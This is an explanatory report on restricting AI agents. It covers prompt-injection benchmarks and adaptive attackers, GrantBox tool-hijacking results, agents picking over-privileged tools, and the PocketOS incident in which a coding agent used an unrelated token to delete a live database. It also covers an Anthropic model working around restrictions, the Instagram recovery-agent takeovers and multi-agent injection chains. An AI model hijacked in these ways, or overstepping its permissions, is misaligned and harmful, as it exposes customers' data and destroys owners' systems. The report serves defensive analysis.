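ClawDocs' *Lightweight Variants*, an unofficial guide, says that none of the small rebuilds it covers, including NanoClaw, can run OpenClaw's skills unchanged. A user who depends on a skill has to adapt it or find a replacement.

The March comparison also shows that a smaller platform can lack protections that a larger one has. IronClaw had no equivalent of OpenClaw's limits on where downloaded skills could write files. By default, its web server also accepted connections on all of the computer's network addresses, while OpenClaw's accepted only local connections. Exposed control interfaces had been one of OpenClaw's first security problems, and leaving out features doesn't by itself prevent them.

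NEAR AI claims that the single checkpoint doesn't reduce what the agent can do. It reports that IronClaw came first on three benchmarks when every platform used the same language model. IronClaw scored 93.5% on PinchBench, which has 147 tasks in areas such as scheduling, email, research and coding. On ClawBench, which uses more than 140 live websites, it scored 88.6%, compared with an average of 83.3%. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, it scored 76.4% and made 15% fewer errors than OpenClaw, which implies that OpenClaw scored about 72%.

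PinchBench and ClawBench are closer to open-ended work than the airline benchmark, and using one model for every platform makes the comparison fairer. But the scores come from the company that sells IronClaw, and they don't isolate the effect of the checkpoint. They also don't measure what a user loses if the platform has no phone app or Discord connection.

Both rebuilds are still general-purpose agents. NanoClaw gives its agent a shell, and IronClaw can build a new sandboxed tool when it lacks one. Their users lose some convenience and integrations but can still give the agent open-ended tasks. The rebuilds suggest that a platform can drop unused code and put firmer limits around the rest without users losing much. They are weaker evidence of what users lose when an agent is restricted to one job.

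### What companies with working agents accept

Companies that already use agents have accepted considerable limits on them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 survey responses about systems in use or being piloted. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The researchers conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability to get more control.

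People remain closely involved in other ways. About 74% of the systems depend mainly on human evaluation, and 92.5% serve people rather than other software. Employees are the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers are the main users of 40%. In interviews, teams said they first released agents inside the company because mistakes there did less damage and more people could supervise. Even systems for outside customers usually support an expert who checks the result.

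Many users can tolerate the delay when a restricted agent sends difficult cases to an employee. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. One team's agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, and another's helps software engineers sort through incidents. If nobody needs an immediate answer, the restriction takes up the employee's time but may not make the service noticeably worse.

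These companies gave increased productivity as a reason for building the agent in 80% of responses, and fewer hours of human work in 72%. They mentioned reducing risk in only 12%. A restriction that protects an agent from rare attacks but sends many ordinary tasks back to employees therefore works against their main reason for having the agent.

Teams in the survey considered reliability their biggest challenge, and a short workflow is easier to test. Their limits were not primarily defences against attackers. A ten-step limit does little to stop data theft, since the email assistant could read a malicious message, look up a record and send the record out in three steps.

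The sample probably makes restrictions look more acceptable than they are. It includes companies whose restricted agents were useful enough to deploy, but not those that gave up because a restricted agent couldn't do the job. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the data dates from April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

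### Where the refused work goes

When an approved agent can't do a task, an employee may do it by hand, ask a colleague, use an unapproved agent or abandon it. Clinton's warning about bans depends on how many employees choose the unapproved agent. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents about their own systems, so their survey can't provide that number.

Vercel describes a more ordinary response, in which employees who got poor answers from d0 lost trust in it and went back to asking analysts in Slack. This took up the analysts' time but didn't send the company's data to an unapproved service. These employees had colleagues who could answer their questions, but someone who has to combine three spreadsheets by the end of the day may have nobody to ask.

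A company could look for both effects by comparing how many outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts before and after it refuses an agent, and by checking whether requests to analysts or support staff have increased. The application count would be a minimum, because it would miss an employee who copies a customer's email into an agent on her own phone.

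## Whether stronger models make restriction unnecessary

If a company could trust its agent's model with broad tools, it could drop many of the agent's restrictions, give it a shell, a browser and the customer database, and turn away less work. To be trusted this way, the model would have to ignore instructions that strangers plant in what it reads. It would also have to use its authority sensibly when nobody is attacking, for example by answering a question about the calendar without opening the mailbox.

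Newer models have made this hope more plausible. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, called the July 2026 model Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 tests of agents using a web browser, though those agents had extra safeguards around the model.

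### Results on a fixed set of attacks

Some of the best results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security-testing company that worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. In public competitions, people wrote attacks against leading models. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on many models and now runs them against newer ones.

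In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1%) and least vulnerable when it called tools directly (0.0%), as the company's email assistant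 does.

Opus 5 scored 4.8% on this larger version, more than double its July result. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun testing with its usual classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model. A score on a fixed benchmark therefore depends on the attacks in the set and how the developer configures the service, as well as on the model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In coding and computer-use tests without the usual safeguards, it also refused malicious requests from its users less often than the other models compared. That matters for the company's email assistant, whose attacker is also its user.

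### What happens when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, because the defence may still fail against attacks tuned to it. The team tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the tuned attacks succeeded.

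Anthropic cites this work and now also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards are probes that check tool outputs for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successes without extra safeguards | Successes with them |
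|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Fixed attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |
| Computer use through the screen | Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding | Shade, earlier version | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 scenarios |

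The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios, although Opus 5 had done well on the fixed attacks in July. Even with the extra safeguards, 18.21% of attempts succeeded. Opus 5.5 could do much better than this and still fail often.

In this last test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when an older model answered the request. Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 64% of the requests as possible cyber misuse and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the classifiers may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. The company using the agent also has to judge the service it gets, including any answers from an older model.

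The test is harsher than most real attacks in some ways. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, while an outsider usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent. An attacker who sent 200 suspicious emails might also attract attention. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

Other attackers might do better than Shade. Gray Swan trained the earlier version against older Claude models and did not adjust it for the newest ones. Anthropic has also found that human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

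Low attack success rates in coding tests have not lasted long. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. In May, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported. By September, a stronger version of Shade was succeeding in more than half of its attempts against Fable 5.1. These tests differ too much to show that the models became weaker, but they show that a better attacker can find vulnerabilities that an earlier one missed.

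### Hijacked tools in GrantBox

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found much higher attack success rates with real tools. The researchers built a test environment called GrantBox and connected it to ten MCP servers, which together had 122 tools for work such as managing cloud computers, databases, email and files. The servers ran in a container that the team could reset after an attack.

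A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. The malicious requests included stealing data, disrupting cloud services and tampering with a user's work, and each came with a plausible reason. The team paired every ordinary request with five malicious ones chosen at random, which gave 500 attacks for each model and each way of running the agent.

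| Model | Attack success when the agent decides step by step | Attack success when it plans first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The average was 84.80%. Planning helped three of the four models. But unlike in the plan-then-execute pattern, the plan only guided the agent, and most attacks still got it to do things outside the plan.

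GPT-5 had leaked nothing in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but those attacks tried only to steal data. GrantBox's attacks were more varied and used cover stories. A company that had seen only the earlier result might have thought it was safe to give GPT-5 a broad set of tools.

GrantBox's attacks did not adapt either, so adaptive attacks could succeed more often against these models. However, the models had no added defences, and all four are older than Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and the strongest Claude models had some of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's fixed attacks.

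### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts, and 95% after about 300.

Measured rates usually rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack on that model. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If those attempts had been independent, at least one success would have been almost certain long before 200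 attempts, but the measured rate at that point was 78.6%.

The rates rise more slowly because successes cluster in certain scenarios. An agent may be vulnerable to almost any attack in one scenario and resist every attack in another, where further attempts don't help the attacker much. In the earlier Shade test, 0.39% of all attempts against Opus 5 with extra safeguards succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 22 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did.

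A company therefore can't calculate its own risk from an average. Its email assistant may withstand hundreds of attacks if it resembles one of the resistant scenarios, but the first few may succeed if it resembles one of the weak ones. The company probably won't know in advance which kind it has.

If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the attempts are not independent, and later ones are more likely to succeed. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then learns enough from the replies to raise the chance to 2% for each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success in the 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 78%.

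Successful attacks can also cluster across companies. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it works on. If a thousand companies use the same model in similar ways, a 1% average success rate may mean that most attacks fail at every company while an occasional one succeeds at nearly all of them.

### How much failure is tolerable

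How low the success rate has to be depends on what the agent can do. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and will accept an expected loss of $1,000. If its assistant can reveal only one customer's record at a time, at a cost of $200 each, the company can tolerate an attack success rate of 0.5%. If the assistant can export the whole customer table, at a cost of $5 million, the rate can be no higher than one in 5 million. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss would want an even lower rate.

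No test can realistically establish a rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about 15 million independent attempts without a success, and Shade made 8,000 in each coding test. Even 15 million failed attempts would show only that the model resists the kind of attacker that made them.

The company can reach the same expected loss by limiting the database connection to one record, which cuts the loss per successful attack from $5 million to $200. The model then needs to meet only the 0.5% standard, which testers can check with a few hundred attempts. The company can therefore use a less reliable model if it tightens the code-enforced limit, or loosen the limit somewhat if the model becomes more reliable.

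### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

A model that resisted every attack could still misuse broad authority through its own choices. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios without an attacker. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools that can each complete it, but three of the tools have more authority than the task requires. For example, an agent checking a calendar can use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that also opens the user's emails and files.

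The weaker tools sometimes return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent can then retry, switch to another weaker tool or use a more powerful one. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. Before the test, two language models and human reviewers checked that the weaker tools were sufficient.

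Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B still did this in about a third of scenarios.

Errors made the agents less careful. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool after trying one weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, so more authority was not the solution, though an engineer might forgive an agent for giving up after two tools had failed. Temporary service failures like these are common.

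Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from using unnecessarily powerful tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models. Their scores on a separate test of harmful requests fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and from 41.9% to 6.7%. Their use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell slightly in one case, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to recognise harmful requests does not teach a model which tools to use for a harmless one, such as checking a calendar.

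Instructions in the system prompt to prefer weaker tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training that rewarded models for finishing with weaker tools and penalised them for switching to stronger ones too early worked better. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.02%, with little effect on its general abilities. This suggests that developers can train models to prefer weaker tools, although the remaining rate is still more than one scenario in four.

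All the tools in ToolPrivBench were simulated. Real agents often have tools that overlap only partly, so it can be unclear whether a weaker tool is sufficient. The results also don't show how much harm choosing needlessly powerful tools would have done, because those tools completed the tasks correctly.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

An agent that looks for a way around an error can do real damage. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a public post. The agent, running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It looked for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.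 The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on that volume.

According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete data. A more careful model might have stopped and asked for help. Limiting the token to domains, or keeping it out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the deletion whatever the model decided. One incident doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, and the account comes from a founder who blamed his suppliers as well as the agent.

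Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its boundaries. The claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, which include simulated scenarios based on real incidents. Agents still exceeded their permitted scope in several tests during 2026.

Such behaviour can be rare and still matter to a company that uses agents heavily. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model had worked around restrictions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At just under that rate, a company with a million completions a month could have nearly 100 such cases. Most might be harmless, but the number of serious ones would again depend on what the agent had permission to do.

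### Results that would settle the disagreement

Supporters of broad agents would have a strong case if a complete product, including its safeguards and any older models it falls back on, withstood attackers who could adapt to that exact version. The attackers should include both skilled people and automated systems, and the agent should have the broad tools its owner wants to give it. The attackers' success rate would have to be tolerable for an agent with that much authority, and remain so as attackers improved. The agent would also have to show restraint with real tools when something failed.

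The browser result for Fable 5.1 comes closest so far, with no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts once the safeguards were on. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and nobody adjusted them after they failed.

The case for restriction would be stronger if new attackers kept restoring high success rates against each new model, as happened in coding tests between February and September. It would be stronger still if the same attacks did much less damage through a narrow agent than through a broad one. Researchers could test this by giving the same model two sets of tools and counting the records stolen and the changes made. GrantBox would suit this experiment because its users can choose which servers to connect.

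Even a perfect score on injection tests would not be enough to secure the company's email assistant. If a customer asks about her neighbour's order, her email contains no hidden instruction for the model to resist. The model needs information about whether she may see the order, which the company has to supply and keep correct. If the company can do that, it can also have the database check her permission before the model receives any order data.

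## How narrow agents still fail

The email about a neighbour's order would be a problem for a narrow agent too. A company can remove the shell, the browser and every unneeded integration, and still have an agent that does its one job for the wrong person. Several narrow agents that pass work to each other can together do what a broad agent does alone. A narrow agent can also gradually become a broad one as its owner adds to its job.

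### The Instagram takeovers

Some jobs require a dangerous ability. An account-recovery agent must be able to hand over an account, and a refund agent must be able to pay out money. An attacker can claim to be someone else and ask for the service the agent provides, without hiding an instruction anywhere.

In spring 2026, attackers exploited High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the software didn't properly check whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account, so it sent links to other addresses too. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity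 such as a code sent to a phone.

The attack took little skill. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which someone tells Meta's support assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant sends a reset code to that address. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified 20,225 people and that, according to a filing in Maine, the takeovers began around 17 April. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, more than six weeks later.

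*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The Obama White House account, unused since 2017, was among those attacked and began posting messages against President Trump.

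The 20,225 people are those who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek notes that the number could be lower, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. Neither total comes with an explanation of the other 14,000 or so accounts, though two-factor authentication may have protected some of them.

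Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The New York Times that internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame, but Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares such bots to human support staff, whom callers have long talked into giving up access to other people's accounts.

A more suspicious model might have turned away some of the attackers, but an honest owner and an impostor can type the same request, and the conversation alone doesn't show which address is on the account. Ordinary code can compare two addresses without error, so the missing check was an example of the API validation that Hong and colleagues recommend. Meta's account of the bug is plausible, but the company is still responsible for connecting an assistant to a reset function that lacked the check.

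Restricting the agent further would not have helped. Meta's March announcement of its support assistant listed only support tasks, such as reporting scams, changing privacy settings and resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). An agent that could only reset passwords would have been just as useful to these attackers.

### Ownership checks and their cost

Meta promised that the relaunched tool would match the address against the account's existing details. People who need account recovery can't log in, so the software has to identify them from details recorded before the request, such as an old email address or phone number.

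That check also rejects some rightful owners, because a user may have lost access to the old address or a hacker may already have replaced it. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security says the assistant was presumably meant to speed up jobs such as relinking a lost email address, and that recovery could otherwise take weeks. With the check in place, an employee has to look at other evidence for these users, but 404 Media reports that people whose accounts had been stolen said they had no way to reach a human.

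Meta has a reason to accept some risk here. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta claimed that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year, and gave AI part of the credit. This is a relative increase, and a 30% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%, so the claim doesn't show how many more people got their accounts back. After the takeovers, Meta decided to leave its other AI support products running and pause one experiment, according to the documents that Isaac and Tan describe.

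A refund agent needs similar checks. Code can confirm that the order belongs to the customer and send the money only to the card that paid for it. This stops a stranger from collecting someone else's refund, but it doesn't stop a customer from falsely claiming that a sofa is broken. A customer who has closed the card will need an employee's help.

A limit on each refund isn't enough either, because an attacker can ask again. If the agent may refund up to $50 without approval, 100 successful requests for $49 cost the company $4,900. The company could also cap the total per customer and per day. A daily cap might have exposed the Instagram attack sooner, since 20,225 takeovers in 44 days is an average of about 460 a day, though they probably weren't spread evenly. But a cap also delays honest customers on a busy day, such as after a product recall.

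### Three narrow agents in a row

Suppose the company splits its email assistant into three agents:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Emails from outside | Tickets |
| Records agent | Tickets and customer records | Notes on tickets |
| Reply agent | Notes on tickets | Messages to customers |

On paper, none of the three agents has the lethal trifecta. The intake agent reads untrusted text, the records agent has access to private data, and the reply agent can communicate externally.

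An attacker emails a company asking for another customer's phone number and words the request like an instruction from the support desk. The intake agent copies it into a ticket. The records agent treats the ticket as a colleague's request, looks up the number and adds it to a note. The reply agent then answers the attacker's email with the contents of the note. Together, the agents have disclosed the number even though each used only the tools its job requires.

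The company mistakenly treated tickets and notes as internal text. The ticket contains the attacker's words, and the note contains the private data the attacker asked for. The reply agent therefore handles untrusted text and private data and can send both outside, which gives it the full trifecta. The company could catch this by applying Meta's Rule of Two if it traced where the notes came from, but not if it looked only at the agent's direct connections.

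Splitting the work may still help a little, because the attack has to get through every step. If each of three agents independently passed it on half the time, one attack in eight would succeed. But agents built on the same model are unlikely to be independent, since wording that works on one may work on all of them.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured attacks of this sort on a test system with six agents. The attacker controlled none of the agents but could supply content that at least one of them processed. Attacks that travelled through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Cascading attacks, in which one manipulated agent caused the whole system to fail, succeeded 28% of the time and did the most damage per success. These rates come from a single test system, so a company with different agents could see much higher or lower ones.

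### Agents that recruit other agents

Researchers have also found the problem in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests and records, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker could exploit this with a planted instruction to carry out unauthorised actions, even with ServiceNow's protection features on. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker could copy sensitive company data, change records and gain further privileges.

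Aaron Costello, who heads AppOmni's research on business software, said the agents were behaving as the default settings allowed, so this wasn't a bug in the AI. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents into teams whose members could work together. An administrator who had checked each agent's permissions separately could therefore have missed what a team could do. Costello's evidence is a demonstration on a real product, which is weaker than a known theft, and AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring such agents.

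AppOmni recommends isolating agents' duties and having a person supervise their actions. Both measures reduce the benefit of letting agents recruit help, because agents that can't do so will leave more requests unfinished, and supervisors may tire of approving actions, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

In another case, AppOmni combined user impersonation with an agent that ServiceNow supplied. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that this agent could create records in any database table. Running under an administrator's identity, it could have created a new user with full administrator access. Costello also found that an agent could run without being deployed to a channel, which many people had assumed was impossible. A company that reviews only the agents its employees talk to would overlook such an agent.

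### Treating other agents' output as untrusted

The records agent would be safer if it treated every ticket as untrusted input. The company could replace the ticket's free text with two fields. The intake agent would choose a category from a fixed list, and code would look up the customer number from the sender's address. The records agent's tool would then return only that customer's record. An attacker who fully controlled the intake agent could choose the wrong category but couldn't name another customer.

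The fixed fields also discard information that honest customers provide. If a customer asks whether a sofa will arrive before they move house, the fields record only "delivery question", and the moving date is lost. The company could add a field for dates, but it would have to foresee the need.

*Conflux* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule based on who influenced an action. Software traces whose text affected each step, including text that only changed which tool the agent chose. An action counts as privilege escalation if any of those people lacked permission for it. In the three-agent example, the customer who wrote the email influenced the lookup. The rule would therefore allow a lookup of her own record but not another customer's, which she has no permission to see, even though the records agent has access to it.

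Useful requests often lead to actions the person asking couldn't perform alone. A customer whose sofa is late has no permission to message the warehouse. If her email leads the agent to ask the warehouse to hurry, a strict reading of the rule would forbid that too. The company would have to explicitly permit customers to trigger that message, along with every other action a stranger's email should be able to trigger.

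Checking messages one at a time can also miss data that leaks gradually. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a malicious or manipulated agent can request data from another over several messages and accumulate what no single message would reveal. One answer might contain a customer's street and a later one her surname. The survey recommends tracking the flow of information between agents, which means keeping a record of what each has already received.

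Third-party agents need even more caution. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) allows for an attacker supplying their system prompts. The paper also assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, agents chose needlessly powerful tools after ordinary errors, which suggests that this assumption is too optimistic.

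### A theory of least autonomy

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel sets out a way to find risky combinations before anyone attacks them. Least privilege concerns what one agent can access, while Parisel's "least autonomy" also counts what the agents it can influence can do.

The method starts with a tree of the company's departments and the files, queues and systems that belong to them. The distance between two resources is

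distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 2. If two resources have only the whole company in common, D is 0. With a sensitivity of 1.75, their distance is 0.875. If they belong to the same division one level down, D is 1 and the distance falls to about 0.22.

The next step maps which agents can influence others. Two agents "meet" if one can write somewhere the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messaging as two-way even when one agent only gives orders, because the reply can carry an attacker's text back. For a shared resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If this reaches a threshold the company sets, the map shows an arrow from the first agent to the second.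 An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that every agent it can reach by following the arrows can do.

A set of agents passes the review if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed distance.
- The company has explicitly permitted every arrow.
- No two agents form a combination that the policy forbids.

Two agents form a forbidden combination if the one that approves access can influence the one that uses it, or if the one that requests access can influence the one that approves it. They also form one if one agent's influence on the other connects parts of the company that are meant to stay separate.

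Parisel works through an invented company with ten agents, a threshold of about 0.22 and a limit of 0.5 on each agent's span. In one pair, the agent seeking access to a release writes the evidence that the other agent reads before deciding whether to grant it. Both agents are well within the limit, so a check of each one alone would pass them, but the review flags them as a pair.

The method works less well on the three customer-service agents. Suppose tickets, notes and outgoing messages belong to the service department, and customer records belong to sales. The intake agent writes tickets and the records agent reads customer records. The distance between those two resources is 0.875, so the map has an arrow between the two agents. But the records agent writes only notes, and the reply agent reads only notes. The distance from a resource to itself is 0, so there is no arrow to the reply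 agent, and the map omits the step in which the data leaves the company.

The review would still flag the intake agent's reach, which at 0.875 exceeds the limit of 0.5. It would also find the missing arrow if the records and reply agents could message each other directly, because the formula would then compare everything they can do. Parisel intends ordinary least privilege to handle a simple handover through a shared file. A company could instead set the threshold to 0, which would draw an arrow for every meeting, but people would then have many more arrows to approve.

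Parisel acknowledges other gaps. The distance doesn't distinguish reading a record from deleting it, and the model doesn't account for the order or timing of actions. An arrow means that influence is possible, whether or not anyone has used it. The model hasn't been tested on a real company, so nobody knows how many of the warnings would be worth acting on.

The calculation takes little computing power. For 30 agents with 20 possible actions each, a computer has at most 30 × 29 × 20², or 348,000, pairs of actions to compare. Most of the effort goes into describing the company's resources, approval rules and agents accurately, and keeping the description up to date. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* predicts that large organisations will run tens of thousands of agents at once and warns that a fixed inventory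 goes out of date almost immediately.

### Permissions that return after deployment

A narrow agent can gain riskier capabilities after a company approves it. At first, the restricted email assistant replies only to the address in the customer's record, so an attacker gains nothing by forging a customer's address. Customers then complain that the assistant can't update their details, so the company lets it change the email address on an account. Now an attacker can forge one email to change the address and send another to ask about the order. The assistant still replies only to the address on record, but that address is now the attacker's.

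Meta planned for its assistant's authority to grow. In March 2026, it said the assistant could act on "a growing set of requests" on Facebook and would later do so on Instagram. The assistant had started helping people log in, in selected cases in the United States and Canada, and Meta intended to extend this help to more countries and more kinds of access problem. This doesn't show that the expansion caused the takeovers, because Meta didn't say in its letter when the faulty code went into use or connect the flaw to the expansion.

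It can be reasonable to add capabilities to a narrow agent, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* allows for it. The danger lies in approving each addition separately, as in the email example, where changing an address and sending an order status both look harmless. The Infosecurity Magazine article gives the hypothetical example of a personnel agent that summarises CVs and receives a general scripting tool, which would also let it send out the applicants' data.

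The remedy is to review all of an agent's permissions, and those of the agents it works with, whenever any of those permissions changes. The company can also put an expiry date on each added permission. But reviews slow down even small improvements, and expiry dates remove permissions that a job needs only rarely. If the refund agent's authority to handle product recalls has expired, someone has to restore it on the day of a recall, when the queue is longest.

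### The damage that restriction still prevents

The Instagram attackers could take over accounts and gain access to private messages, dates of birth and linked services. But they had to take over accounts one at a time, and they reportedly failed when the owner had two-factor authentication. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security reported that nobody had breached Meta's back-end database. A support agent with a shell and a general connection to that database might have exposed every account at once, including those with two-factor authentication.

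The narrow ability also made the attack easier to contain. With a broader agent, investigators would have had to find out which files it had opened, which commands it had run and what it had left behind. On the day it identified the problem, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty code. It also required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity again, but these measures could not help people whose messages a stranger had already read.

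Similarly, an attacker who manipulates all three customer-service agents can obtain customer records, but can't delete orders or issue refunds, because no agent in the chain has a tool for either. The savings can be large even if the agents are easy to fool. If each stolen record costs the company $200, as in the earlier example, an attacker who obtains one record with each of 200 emails would cost it $40,000. A single export of the whole customer table through a broad agent would cost it $5 million.
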